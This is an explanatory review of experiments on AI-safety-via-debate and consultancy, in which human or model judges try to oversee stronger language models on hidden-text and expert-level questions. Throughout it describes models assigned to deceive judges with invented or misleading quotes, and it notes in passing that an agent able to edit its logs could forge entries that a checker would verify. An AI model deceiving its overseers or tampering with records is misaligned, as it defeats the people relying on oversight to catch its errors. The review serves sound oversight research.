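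GPT-4 was worse than people at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, apparently because its failed attempts to deceive were easier to recognize than its honest arguments. Participants reported that GPT-4 often revealed that it was arguing for the wrong answer when they asked about the other one. Human consultants who were assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's weakness may partly result from its training to be helpful and honest. If so, judges were less accurate with human consultants partly because people were more willing to deceive, as well as more skilled at it.

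This also helps explain why GPT-4 debates did no better than GPT-4 consultancies. A second debater is useful for exposing lies that the judge would otherwise believe, and there were few of those. GPT-4 was also bad at presenting evidence. In debates it quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated it much lower for engaging with its opponent's arguments. The researchers add that they may not have worked hard enough on its instructions. The result shows that debate isn't automatically better than a single adviser, but it is weak evidence about models trained to debate.

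The judges' mistakes give some indirect support for the claim about skill. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story, which a stronger debater might have found. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and a stronger consultant would presumably hide it better. Each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes. As Michael and colleagues point out, a stronger honest debater would also face a stronger liar, so the net effect still needs to be tested.

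### Why the results changed between 2022 and 2023

The two experiments measured debate against different baselines, so their results don't contradict each other. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who has the story and both sides' excerpts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested whether two debaters help a judge more than one consultant does. The same debates could fail the first test and pass the second. Parrish and colleagues didn't run a consultancy, and Michael and colleagues didn't give judges the quotes without the arguments, so the published numbers can't show what either experiment would have found with the other's baseline.

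Hiding the story probably explains most of the gain over unaided judgement. The 2022 judges could reach between 62% and 70% accuracy by searching the text for 90 seconds, so the arguments had less to add than they would for a judge without the text, who starts at about 50%. The most useful evidence comes from GPT-4's debates, which were repetitive and offered little evidence. Judges still reached 78%, so a judge who can't see the story can learn a great deal without expert debaters. Khan and colleagues later found that human judges' accuracy rose from 60% unaided to 88% with language models as debaters. Skill may well have been decisive in beating a consultant, however, since human debaters managed it and GPT-4 did not.

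Length is a weaker explanation. Parrish and colleagues found that adding a round of rebuttals did not improve accuracy, but they tested this only with judges who could read the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates between trained language models. Michael and colleagues attribute a third of the mistakes in their debates to judges who stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing their minds. But the judges chose when to stop, so the experiment does not show how accurate they would have been at a fixed length. Michael and colleagues also suggest, though none of these comparisons tests it, that the threat of another round matters more than the number of rounds, because a debater who may always have to answer for a lie has less reason to risk one.

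The effect of practice is impossible to isolate because other things changed between 2022 and 2023 as well, including access to the story. The 2023 debaters came largely from a competitive team, and they and the judges worked together for months, learned the right answer after each session and met to discuss what had gone wrong. Judges could also question the debaters, which was not possible in 2022. The one-turn experiment gives a rough idea of the effect of practice alone. Its judges improved by about four points as they completed more questions, and the gain was similar with and without arguments.

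Parrish and colleagues came close to separating some of these explanations. In the pilot for their two-turn experiment, judges answered before they had access to the story, some with excerpts and arguments and some with excerpts only. The paper reports how long these judgements took but not how accurate they were. A new experiment could collect one set of debates and show the transcripts to different groups of judges, with the story either hidden or available for 90 seconds, and with the rebuttals either included or removed. Two more groups, one with only the quotes and one with a consultant, would supply both baselines. Reusing transcripts would save a lot of money, since writing the debates takes the most time. But debaters who expect the judge to search the story may argue more honestly than debaters who don't, so at least some debates would have to be written separately for each kind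 of access.

### People as stand-ins for AI debaters

Researchers first argued for using people as debaters when language models could not debate at all. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that research on how people behave in these protocols need not wait for machine learning to catch up. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes and Christiano treated human experts as a simulation of expert AI systems. They reasoned that if no mechanism could get human experts to give a layperson honest help, it would probably be hard to train superhuman systems to do so.

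The human debaters in the 2023 experiment could deceive competently, which GPT-4 could not do. They could also work out for themselves how to win, whereas GPT-4's results depended on how well the researchers had written its instructions.

But people cannot search for the best way to deceive a judge as thoroughly as a model can when training pushes it to find one over a very large number of debates. Michael and colleagues accept that a winning strategy for liars may exist and that their debaters may have missed it or given up too early. If so, some of the 84% reflects mistakes by the dishonest side. The human experiment took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this work, took the amount of effort as a sign that few easy ways to raise accuracy on QuALITY might remain.

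The participants were also each other's equals. They swapped roles, so judges often had experience defending wrong answers. They shared tactics such as asking for the text around a quote and presenting a consultant with the story that the other answer would imply. Someone judging a superhuman system could not have experience arguing at its level, so their questions might be much less effective.

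## Language models debating a hidden text

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4 debating each other helped judges no more than a single GPT-4 consultant did. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues used the same collection of stories with language models as debaters, and debate helped judges much more than a single consultant did. Using models also let them vary how persuasive the debaters were, which is hard to do with people.

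### Questions, debaters and judges

The questions were about the Gutenberg science-fiction stories in QuALITY. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges were unlikely to have read them. Khan and colleagues filtered the questions much as Michael and colleagues had. They kept hard questions that every untimed reader found unambiguous and on which those readers all agreed, and they left out questions that a sentence or two would clearly settle.

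As before, the debaters argued for the correct answer and the best distractor. A tempting wrong answer improves the debate because models tend to concede when they can't find an argument for their side. A long story nearly always contains a passage that seems to support a plausible distractor.

Both debaters got the same instructions apart from their assigned answers. They made private notes before each of the three rounds, with advice to give the judge some context in the first, attack the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. Model judges prefer longer arguments even when they are worse, so the experimenters asked for about 100 words and rejected anything under 70 or over 150. Consultants could write twice as much.

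The quote checker is a simple program that searches the story for an exact match to any quotation a debater puts in tags, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quote as verified if it finds a match and unverified if even one word differs. The experimenters told the judge to trust only verified quotes. At first the model judges ignored this instruction, and their accuracy stayed about the same when the experimenters changed verified labels to unverified ones. After the experimenters rewrote the instructions, accuracy was low when they changed the labels on the honest debater's quotes and high when they changed the labels on the dishonest debater's quotes.

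To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which means generating N versions of an argument (16 in the main experiment) and keeping the best. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo that had not seen the story read each version next to a dummy reply, in which the opponent only insisted on being right, and estimated how likely it would be to side with the debater. The version with the highest estimate went into the debate. This selects for persuasiveness and doesn't need an answer key.

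Khan and colleagues chose 21 human judges from 30 recruits after two weeks of training and testing. They based the choice on how often each recruit agreed with the other judges and how well each explained their verdicts. They ignored accuracy on the hard questions so that the answer key would not affect the selection. During the main test, the judges never learned whether they had been right. Some read finished transcripts, and others could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds.

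### How accurate the judges were

| Condition | Model judge (GPT-4-Turbo) | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge has the story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The human test used only 47 questions, which produced 953 judgements, and the main results for the model judge come from a set of the same size. If each question counts as one independent trial, the model judge's 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The six-point gap between consultancy and direct answering could easily be due to chance. Debate's lead over consultancy is probably real, because it also appeared on a separate set of 400 questions with every judge model, although weaker judges benefited less. With human judges, debate's lead is clear when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and marginal when they could ask questions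 (p = 0.048).

Khan and colleagues measured the 60% human baseline in a later test with 24 other questions, because a judge who has seen a question once can't answer it afresh. The 28-point gain therefore comes from comparing scores on different questions. The gain is too large for the difference in questions to explain all of it, but the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

People were about as accurate with GPT-4 consultants in this experiment (78%) as in the one by Michael and colleagues (80%), but their accuracy after debates rose from 78% to 88%. Best-of-16 sampling is probably not the main reason, because human accuracy after debates between GPT-4 models was between 86% and 92% in every one of a series of preliminary experiments, including the first, which used an older version of GPT-4 and no selection of arguments. Better instructions for the debaters may have mattered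 more, and so may the choice of questions and judges. Neither experiment was designed to separate these factors.

Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since judges can use questions to direct the debate towards whatever is unclear. Human judges were slightly underconfident after debates, which makes their verdicts easier to use. Discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Model judges were overconfident, so a developer would gain much less by keeping only their confident verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, was sometimes more than 98% sure of one answer and then more than 98% sure of the other when the experimenters swapped the order of the debaters.

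### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

Khan and colleagues define persuasiveness as the ability to win over the judge, whichever answer the debater has to defend. They measured it with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

of their debates. They set the rating of an ordinary Claude 2.1, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to zero. Averaged over the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, so it should beat Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time. The pair argued each question twice and swapped answers in between, so that neither gained from being assigned the truth more often.

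Twenty debaters received ratings in a tournament with 291 questions. The debaters came from four models, with different amounts of sampling or with a critic that suggested improvements. Then each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. The higher a debater's rating, the more accurate the judge was.

Accuracy rose in the experiment because stronger debaters improved more at arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Each debater has a separate rating for each of these tasks. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A difference of 100 points gives an accuracy of 64%, and 200 points gives 76%. Adding 50 points to both ratings would not change the accuracy.

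Consultancy went the other way. As consultants became better at winning over the judge, accuracy fell. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge in a share c of the cases where it is right and a share w of the cases where it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

(c + 1 − w) / 2.

If the consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time when arguing for the right answer (c) and 60% of the time when arguing for the wrong one (w), the judge is right 65% of the time. If a more persuasive consultant raises c to 95% and w to 90%, the judge is right only 52.5% of the time. The consultant was already convincing when it was right, so nearly all the improvement came from deceiving the judge more often. A consultant that always convinces the judge leaves accuracy at 50%, and Khan and colleagues include this point when they fit a line to their results. Part of the downward trend is therefore arithmetic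 and would appear with any judge who becomes gullible enough, but it also reflects a weakness of relying on one adviser. In a debate one side has to lose, so more persuasive debaters don't automatically make the judge believe more falsehoods.

The evidence for debate's upward trend is weaker with human judges. People were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo than when they were GPT-4 models. However, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced very similar results despite ratings 139 points apart, more than twice the difference between Claude 2.1 and the best GPT-4-Turbo debater. Evidently, model judges and people are not persuaded by quite the same things. Kenton and colleagues, who tested more kinds of task with model judges, also found that stronger debaters helped, but the effect was smaller.

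It is also unclear whether the honest debater's advantage comes from the truth or from the model's own beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they already held, although their arguments for the opposite side could be more elaborate and of higher quality. After reading a QuALITY story, GPT-4-Turbo picks the correct answer 92.5% of the time, so its beliefs nearly always match the answer key. Khan and colleagues acknowledge a related worry, that their models tended towards honesty because of RLHF and that debate might not work with deceptive models. An experimenter could separately analyse the questions a debater gets wrong even after reading the story. The advantage comes from the truth if judges still favour the correct answer on those questions, but debate is mostly transmitting the model's beliefs if they favour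 its mistaken answer.

The amount of optimisation also matters. Choosing the best of 16 arguments is weak optimisation compared with training, and GPT-4-Turbo showed no further gain when choosing from 32. In an online discussion of the paper, one author said he would not be surprised if people who knew their judge was a language model found strange tactics that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

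### How much of the gain comes from quotes

Khan and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component of the debate at a time, to find out what the judge was using. GPT-4-Turbo served as both judge and debaters, and the debaters could use only verified quotes, only their own arguments, or both. The judge's accuracy was highest with quotes only, lower with both (the normal format), and lowest with arguments only. Consultancy showed the same effect, as experts could lie more easily when they could not quote and much less easily when they could only quote.

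So this judge did better with the quotes alone than with the quotes and the debaters' own words. Khan and colleagues kept both because that format is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern among people who could search the story, who did slightly better with both sides' excerpts alone than with excerpts and arguments. The ablation used only a model judge, so it doesn't show that arguments would mislead people in Khan and colleagues' setting. But in a survey during the preliminary experiments, 81% of the 16 human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes.

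The same paper also found that stronger debaters used longer quotes and more verified ones, while weaker debaters invented more of theirs. Persuasiveness on this task therefore seems to depend largely on finding and copying the right passage. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, so the third round, in which debaters answer criticism, didn't measurably improve accuracy.

The second debater may still be useful despite the quotes-only result, because two opponents chose those quotes and each had a reason to find whatever the other would rather leave out. An experimenter could measure what the contest adds by comparing how well judges do with these quotes and with passages of the same total length chosen by ordinary search software. If judges did just as well with the software's passages, the contest would be adding little.

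For every wrong verdict by a human judge, Khan and colleagues also read the transcript and the judge's explanation, and checked the relevant parts of the story. The judges got 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies wrong, or roughly 60 debates and 100 consultancies. A wrong verdict could have several causes.

| Cause | Wrong debate verdicts | Wrong consultancy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the correct answer chose its evidence poorly | 67% | 13% |
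| It did not respond adequately to its opponent | 26% | – |
| Quotes could hardly show that the answer was correct | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread something or overlooked key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14% | 4% |
| The judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |

In most of the debates the judge got wrong, the story contained a passage that proved the correct answer or refuted the liar, but the honest debater failed to use it, sometimes repeating an earlier quote instead. Faults in the judge's logic appeared in only 2% of these debates. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters were limiting accuracy. If better debaters would improve the results mostly by finding better passages, the experiment tests debaters' ability to find evidence at least as much as their ability to argue.

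### One question with and without the quote checker

In an invented story, Captain Oren turns a supply ship back before it reaches a mining colony. The question is why he turned back. The correct answer is that he found mould in the cargo, and the wrong one is that his crew threatened to mutiny.

Without the checker, the liar makes up a line in which the first mate says, "Turn her round, Captain, or we will do it for you." The honest debater objects that no such line exists and quotes a real one, "Every crate was furred with grey mould." The liar replies that this line is the fake. The judge can only guess which story sounds more likely.

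The checker labels the mate's threat unverified, so the liar has to look for a real quote. The liar picks "By the third week none of the men would speak to him" and presents it as a sign of the coming mutiny. The honest debater quotes the next sentence, which explains that Oren had won all their wages at cards, and then the line about the mould. The judge can now see that the liar's quote is real but irrelevant.

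A simple model shows what the checker contributed. Let h be the share of questions on which the honest debater can produce a convincing passage and l the share on which the liar can. The judge sides with whoever has one and guesses if both or neither do. The judge's accuracy is then

1/2 + (h − l)/2.

Without a checker, anyone can write a convincing passage, so h and l are both 100% and accuracy is 50%. Suppose the checker reduces h to 80% and l to 30%. Accuracy rises to 75%. If the honest debater then gets better at searching and h rises to 95%, accuracy reaches 82.5%, although nobody is reasoning any better. If the liar also gets better at finding misleading passages and l rises to 50%, accuracy falls to 72.5%.

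The model leaves out the work of explaining why a genuine quote is misleading, but real debates include some of that work. Khan and colleagues reproduce a debate about a girl called Teena who goes on a hike with her neighbour Eddie. One debater says that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike and quotes him explaining nuclear reactions. The other points out that the explanation comes from a conversation over dinner after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The checker verified the quotes on both sides, so the judge still had to work out the order of events, but that took one short step from a passage that was easy to understand.

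### Whether the task tests more than retrieval

Critics of hidden-text debates say they mainly test retrieval, the ability to find relevant passages, while software confirms that the passages are real. Kenton and colleagues argue that when debaters differ from the judge only in access to the text, it is hard to evaluate the advantages that theory predicts for debate. They want the gap to come from several abilities, including reasoning and creativity. The theory concerns how debate can reduce a claim too complex for the judge to a step the judge can check. But GPT-4-Turbo did well on Khan and colleagues' questions once it had the story, so the questions were not too complex for the judge.

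The checker also does part of the judge's job. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which hides nothing from the judge, finds that debate helps only if the judge treats a critic's speeches as claims to verify rather than testimony to summarise. A judge who has not read the story can't verify anything independently, so the software does it. Success with a hidden text therefore doesn't show that the judge would check claims properly without the software's labels.

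*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same kind of debate, argues that hiding the story makes the result more sensitive to reasoning skill, because the judge must decide solely on the quality of the arguments. The quote ablation counts against this, at least with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Removing the arguments made the judge more accurate, which should not have happened if their quality decided the outcome.

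A better defence is that future systems will have read things that people haven't. An AI agent may work on a codebase of two million lines, or leave a week of activity logs that no one has time to read. Its supervisor may be able to understand any given page but not know which page matters. Two debaters who have read everything could find it, and software could confirm that the lines they quote are in the files. In that situation, we need to test retrieval, and a hidden story is a reasonable stand-in for the code or logs.

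The defence holds if a few short extracts can settle the question, the supervisor can understand them, and the debaters can't alter the record. A dispute about whether an agent sent a file to an outside address would often qualify, because one line in a log might prove that it did. Many questions about code would not qualify, because a fault may come from the way five functions in different files interact. Quoting all five proves that they exist, but doesn't help a supervisor who can't follow the interaction. The critics are right about such cases, because the difficulty is in the reasoning.

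The record itself can also be wrong. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) presents GopherCite, a language model that backs each answer with a passage from a source. The paper warns that even good sources contain errors and that a single quote can be cherry-picked. It suggests that an opponent could expose cherry-picking with further quotes, as happened in the debate about Teena. An opponent helps less if both debaters rely on the same false source. This can't happen with a short story, because its text is true by definition. But it can happen with a log that the agent was able to edit, since the checker would verify a forged entry as readily as a genuine one.

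Hiding the story also makes the judge more helpless than a real supervisor would be. A person overseeing work on a codebase can open the files and search them, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges could not look at the story. A fair baseline for overseeing a codebase would be a supervisor with search software and limited time, which is close to what Parrish and colleagues tested in 2022. Searching alone would presumably work less well than it did for their judges if the record were thousands of times longer than a story, but an experimenter would have to show that. Letting debaters quote without limit would cause the opposite problem, because the judge could then read the whole text. Anthropic set no limit on quotation in its 2023 debate experiments, but planned to penalise debaters who tried to quote the whole passage.

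The dispute affected how the paper describes its results. The abstract of the first version said, without naming a task, that debate consistently helped models and people answer questions. In the online discussion, a reader who liked the paper called this overstated. He objected that the result covered one collection of questions, that the judges were as capable as the debaters except that they couldn't see the text, and that, as far as he knew, there were negative results elsewhere. He thought readers should conclude that the researchers had found a case where debate works well, which is a weaker conclusion than that they had chosen an interesting task and found that debate worked on it. Another reader made a similar complaint about the title, which is unqualified and in the present tense.

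The author who replied largely agreed. He said they had been trying to keep the abstract short and would add caveats, and he confirmed that they had tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY. They had tried debates without hidden text for a few weeks and found no benefit, which he regarded as weak evidence because the debaters had no training and the only capable judges were as strong as the debaters. He said he would count it against debate if debates between next-generation models failed to help GPT-4 on tasks where those models were much better. In the current abstract, Khan and colleagues name QuALITY and describe the judges as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, but the title is unchanged.

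### Knowledge that nobody can quote

Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise a liar could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell. They expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They also point out that a stronger model may know things from its training that are hard to cite and hard to check with any particular tool.

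How serious this is depends on why the knowledge can't be quoted. Debate can still establish that something never happened, even though no passage says so. For example, if the honest debater claims that Captain Oren never contacted the colony, the opponent needs to quote only one line to refute this. If an able opponent who has read the whole text can't produce that line, the judge has good reason to believe the claim. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* makes this point about negative evidence, and adds that statistical claims need a stronger protocol.

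For example, suppose that 5,200 of the 10,000 requests in a log failed and the question is whether most of them did. One debater quotes ten failures and the other quotes ten successes. All 20 quotes are genuine, and either debater could keep quoting for as long as the rules allowed, so the quotes don't help the judge decide which outcome was more common. A program that counted the failures would answer the question, provided that someone could define a failure precisely enough. Different kinds of claims need different checkers, and software that looks for matching text can check only whether a quote appears in the log.

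Answers that depend on interpretation are harder. A story may make a character's motive clear through hints spread over 20 pages, none of them conclusive. This probably explains many of the mistakes that Khan and colleagues attribute to answers that are hard to demonstrate with quotes. Their 26% is a share of wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how often judges get such questions wrong. To measure that, an experimenter could have readers mark before any debate whether one passage, several passages or no manageable set of passages would settle each question, then report accuracy for each group. A large drop in the last group would show how much of debate's overall success depends on quotable answers.

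The hardest case is judgement acquired from experience. A model trained on millions of medical scans may recognise a tumour without being able to point to any feature that a doctor would accept as proof. Its track record could show that it is usually right about scans, but both sides in a debate are usually copies of the same model and share that record, so the judge can't use it to work out which side is lying about this scan. The judge would need a test that could settle the question, such as a biopsy, or would have to wait to see whether the shadow on the scan grows.

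## Questions that only experts can answer

When a question requires specialist training, experimenters don't need to hide a text from the judge to create an expertise gap. The judge lacks knowledge that takes years to acquire, and a short quotation will rarely supply it.

### How experts wrote and tested GPQA

The best-known collection of such questions is GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. Its main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. The question writers had doctorates in these subjects or were studying for them. They aimed to make the questions "Google-proof", meaning that a clever person from outside the field couldn't answer them even with a search engine.

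After an expert wrote a question, a second expert in the same subject answered it and commented on it. The writer then revised the question, and a third expert answered the new version. Three people with expertise in a different subject then tried it. They could use the web but not AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour on a question on average. Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and the outsiders didn't, so they earned less for questions that were hard only because they were confusing.

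The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and the outsiders 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the experts' mistakes were slips that they recognised after reading the writer's explanation, and leaving these out raises their score to 74%. An independent expert therefore did not confirm the answer key for up to 26% of the questions. Some of those answers may be wrong or open to dispute, while some of the questions may have been too hard for the expert who checked them.

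The Diamond subset contains 198 questions, broadly those that both experts got right and most outsiders got wrong, so its answer key is more reliable. However, the same experts' accuracy on Diamond is not a fair measure of human ability, because Rein and colleagues chose the questions partly by whether those experts got them right.

GPQA was designed with oversight experiments in mind. In 2023 it suited sandwiching experiments well, because GPT-4 scored 39%, a little above the non-experts and far below the experts.

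### What changes when debaters outscore the experts

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 96% on Diamond, or about 190 of the 198 questions. Two years earlier, the company had found that its o1 model outscored people with doctorates it had recruited to answer Diamond questions. A strong debater therefore no longer scores between outsiders and experts on this test. The answer key is still useful because the writers had time to construct their questions and other experts checked them, but when a strong model's answer differs from the key, the model may be right.

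*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later project, gives a rough idea of how many Diamond questions are doubtful. Experts wrote a correct and a flawed solution to each of the 198 questions, and they judged the question and answer options to be clear for 382 of the 396 solutions, which corresponds to 191 questions. The other seven make up 3.5% of Diamond, close to the 4% that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, though they may not be the same questions.

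Errors in the answer key affect a debate experiment in a predictable way. Suppose the key has the two debated answers the wrong way round on a share e of the questions, and the judge picks the answer that is really correct in a share a of all debates. The accuracy that the experimenter measures is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If e is 4%, a judge who is right 70% of the time scores 68.4%, and one who is right 80% of the time scores 77.6%. A ten-point difference between two protocols shrinks only to 9.2 points, so the experimenter can still compare them. But a perfect judge would score 96%, so nobody could use this key to show that a protocol gets 99% of answers right. Picking the most tempting wrong answer for the debate could also raise e, because an answer that tempts an expert is more likely than the others to be correct after all.

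A score well above 96% would be suspicious in this example, because the judge would have to reproduce mistakes in the answer key to reach it. This could happen through contamination, when a model has seen the questions and answers in its training data. Rein and colleagues asked people not to post the questions online, but developers have used the collection for three years. Contamination does the most damage if it affects the judge, who will then score well alone and gain little from debate. It is less of a problem in debaters, since the experimenter wants them to know which side is right. However, the score of debaters who have memorised the answers would overstate how well they reason, and they might be unable to explain those answers.

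The choice of judge therefore matters more than it did in 2023. If a model judge scores 90% alone on the two-answer version, debate can add at most ten points, and errors in the answer key could hide much of that gain. Human non-experts still have a lot of room to improve. But an experimenter who lets them search the web now has to keep AI-written answers out of the search results, or the judge will get expert help from outside the debate.

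### Giving a non-expert one model to consult

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first sandwiching experiment with people who lacked the relevant knowledge. Participants chatted freely with a model built by Anthropic, rather than judging a debate, and then chose one of four answers. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The others came from QuALITY and had a five-minute limit, which was too short for participants to read the story.

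| | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone, but each task's results come from only four people. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each task and left out one who scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The exclusion was reasonable, since someone who already outperforms the model can't play the non-expert, but the need for it is one more reason to test what judges know before an experiment.

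The participants also learned the correct answer after each question. They sometimes accepted false claims that the model stated confidently. When the combined vote of all four reached the highest possible confidence, it was right on 81% of the MMLU questions and 88% of the QuALITY questions.

It is less clear that the participants were overseeing the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants had sent fewer messages on MMLU questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). They did best when they sent none. This may be partly because people talk longer about harder questions, but it led Recchia and colleagues to suggest that participants were simply answering the question if they knew the answer and otherwise believing the model.

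A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could explain. If people who don't know an answer guess among four options, a score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they rely on the model for the other 57%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, as it is overall. Their accuracy would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. The calculation is generous to the strategy, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. Still, it shows that a person and a model can do much better together than apart even if the person never catches the model in a mistake.

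For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual result. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on this task. Participants often asked the model for a quote and then checked for it in the story, which they couldn't do on MMLU because they had no text to check against.

Relying on the model becomes a worse form of oversight as the model gets stronger. If the model is right 96% of the time, a person who always believes it will also score 96% but will miss all its mistakes. Experimenters should therefore report how often judges reject the model's wrong answers, as well as the judges' overall accuracy.

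### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better by looking things up. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Domain experts verified the answers. Each participant first gave a probability for each option, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised the probabilities, and spent about 20 minutes on online research before deciding. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

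Because GPT-4 argued for its own answer, this was open consultancy. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to investigate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without doing any research.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research helped somewhat. But people tended to treat finding nothing against the answer as a reason to believe it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a tendency to look for and trust information that supports what one already thinks. The topics were also so difficult that 20 minutes may not have been enough to recognise contrary evidence. Experts who examined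 the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

Debate ought to help with this problem because it rewards one side for finding evidence the judge would otherwise miss. Recchia and colleagues tested a small version in an earlier experiment, in which 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 about similar questions. Those who also read one argument for each option scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The four-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and neither side could reply to the other, so the result is weak evidence about a full debate. But it shows that reading two opposing arguments isn't enough to make a non-expert more accurate than the model.

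The experiment also supports the suspicion that ordinary consultancy is too weak a baseline. A judge who always trusts a consultant with a randomly assigned answer will be right 50% of the time, but one who always trusted GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a leading model.

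### Judges who already have an opinion

In these experiments the judge's opinion came mostly from the model. People also bring their own opinions, and two debate experiments measured them in advance.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds or acted as a single consultant, and judges could question them. The models received relevant sources and had to cite them.

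*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used subjects on which people would have weaker opinions. It has ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false, for each of ten technical topics, including mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound or that they haven't. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded some research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably choose the second.

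The experimenters aimed for equal numbers of judges with right and wrong general beliefs, and removed people at random from the larger group when necessary. With only one group, they could measure either the harm debate does to judges who start out right or the good it does for those who start out wrong, but not both. Balancing the groups also makes the result less likely to depend on which kind of judge happened to sign up.

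The table gives judges' accuracy before and after each protocol.

| Topic | General belief | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 | Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Technical topics | Right | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Technical topics | Wrong | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

On COVID-19, debate raised judges' overall accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a mainstream judge who had been right, the judge switched to that answer about 60% of the time. In debates, mainstream judges heard the same false case along with a reply, and they switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% for consultancy.

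Among sceptical judges, debate finished 4.7 points ahead of consultancy. The paper's text reports this difference as not statistically significant (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The higher p-value fits such a small difference better. Sceptical judges also started with almost the same accuracy as mainstream ones, so their general views hardly put them at a disadvantage on these claims. The experiment shows that debate can help people with different opinions, but it provides less evidence that debate can overcome a strong false belief.

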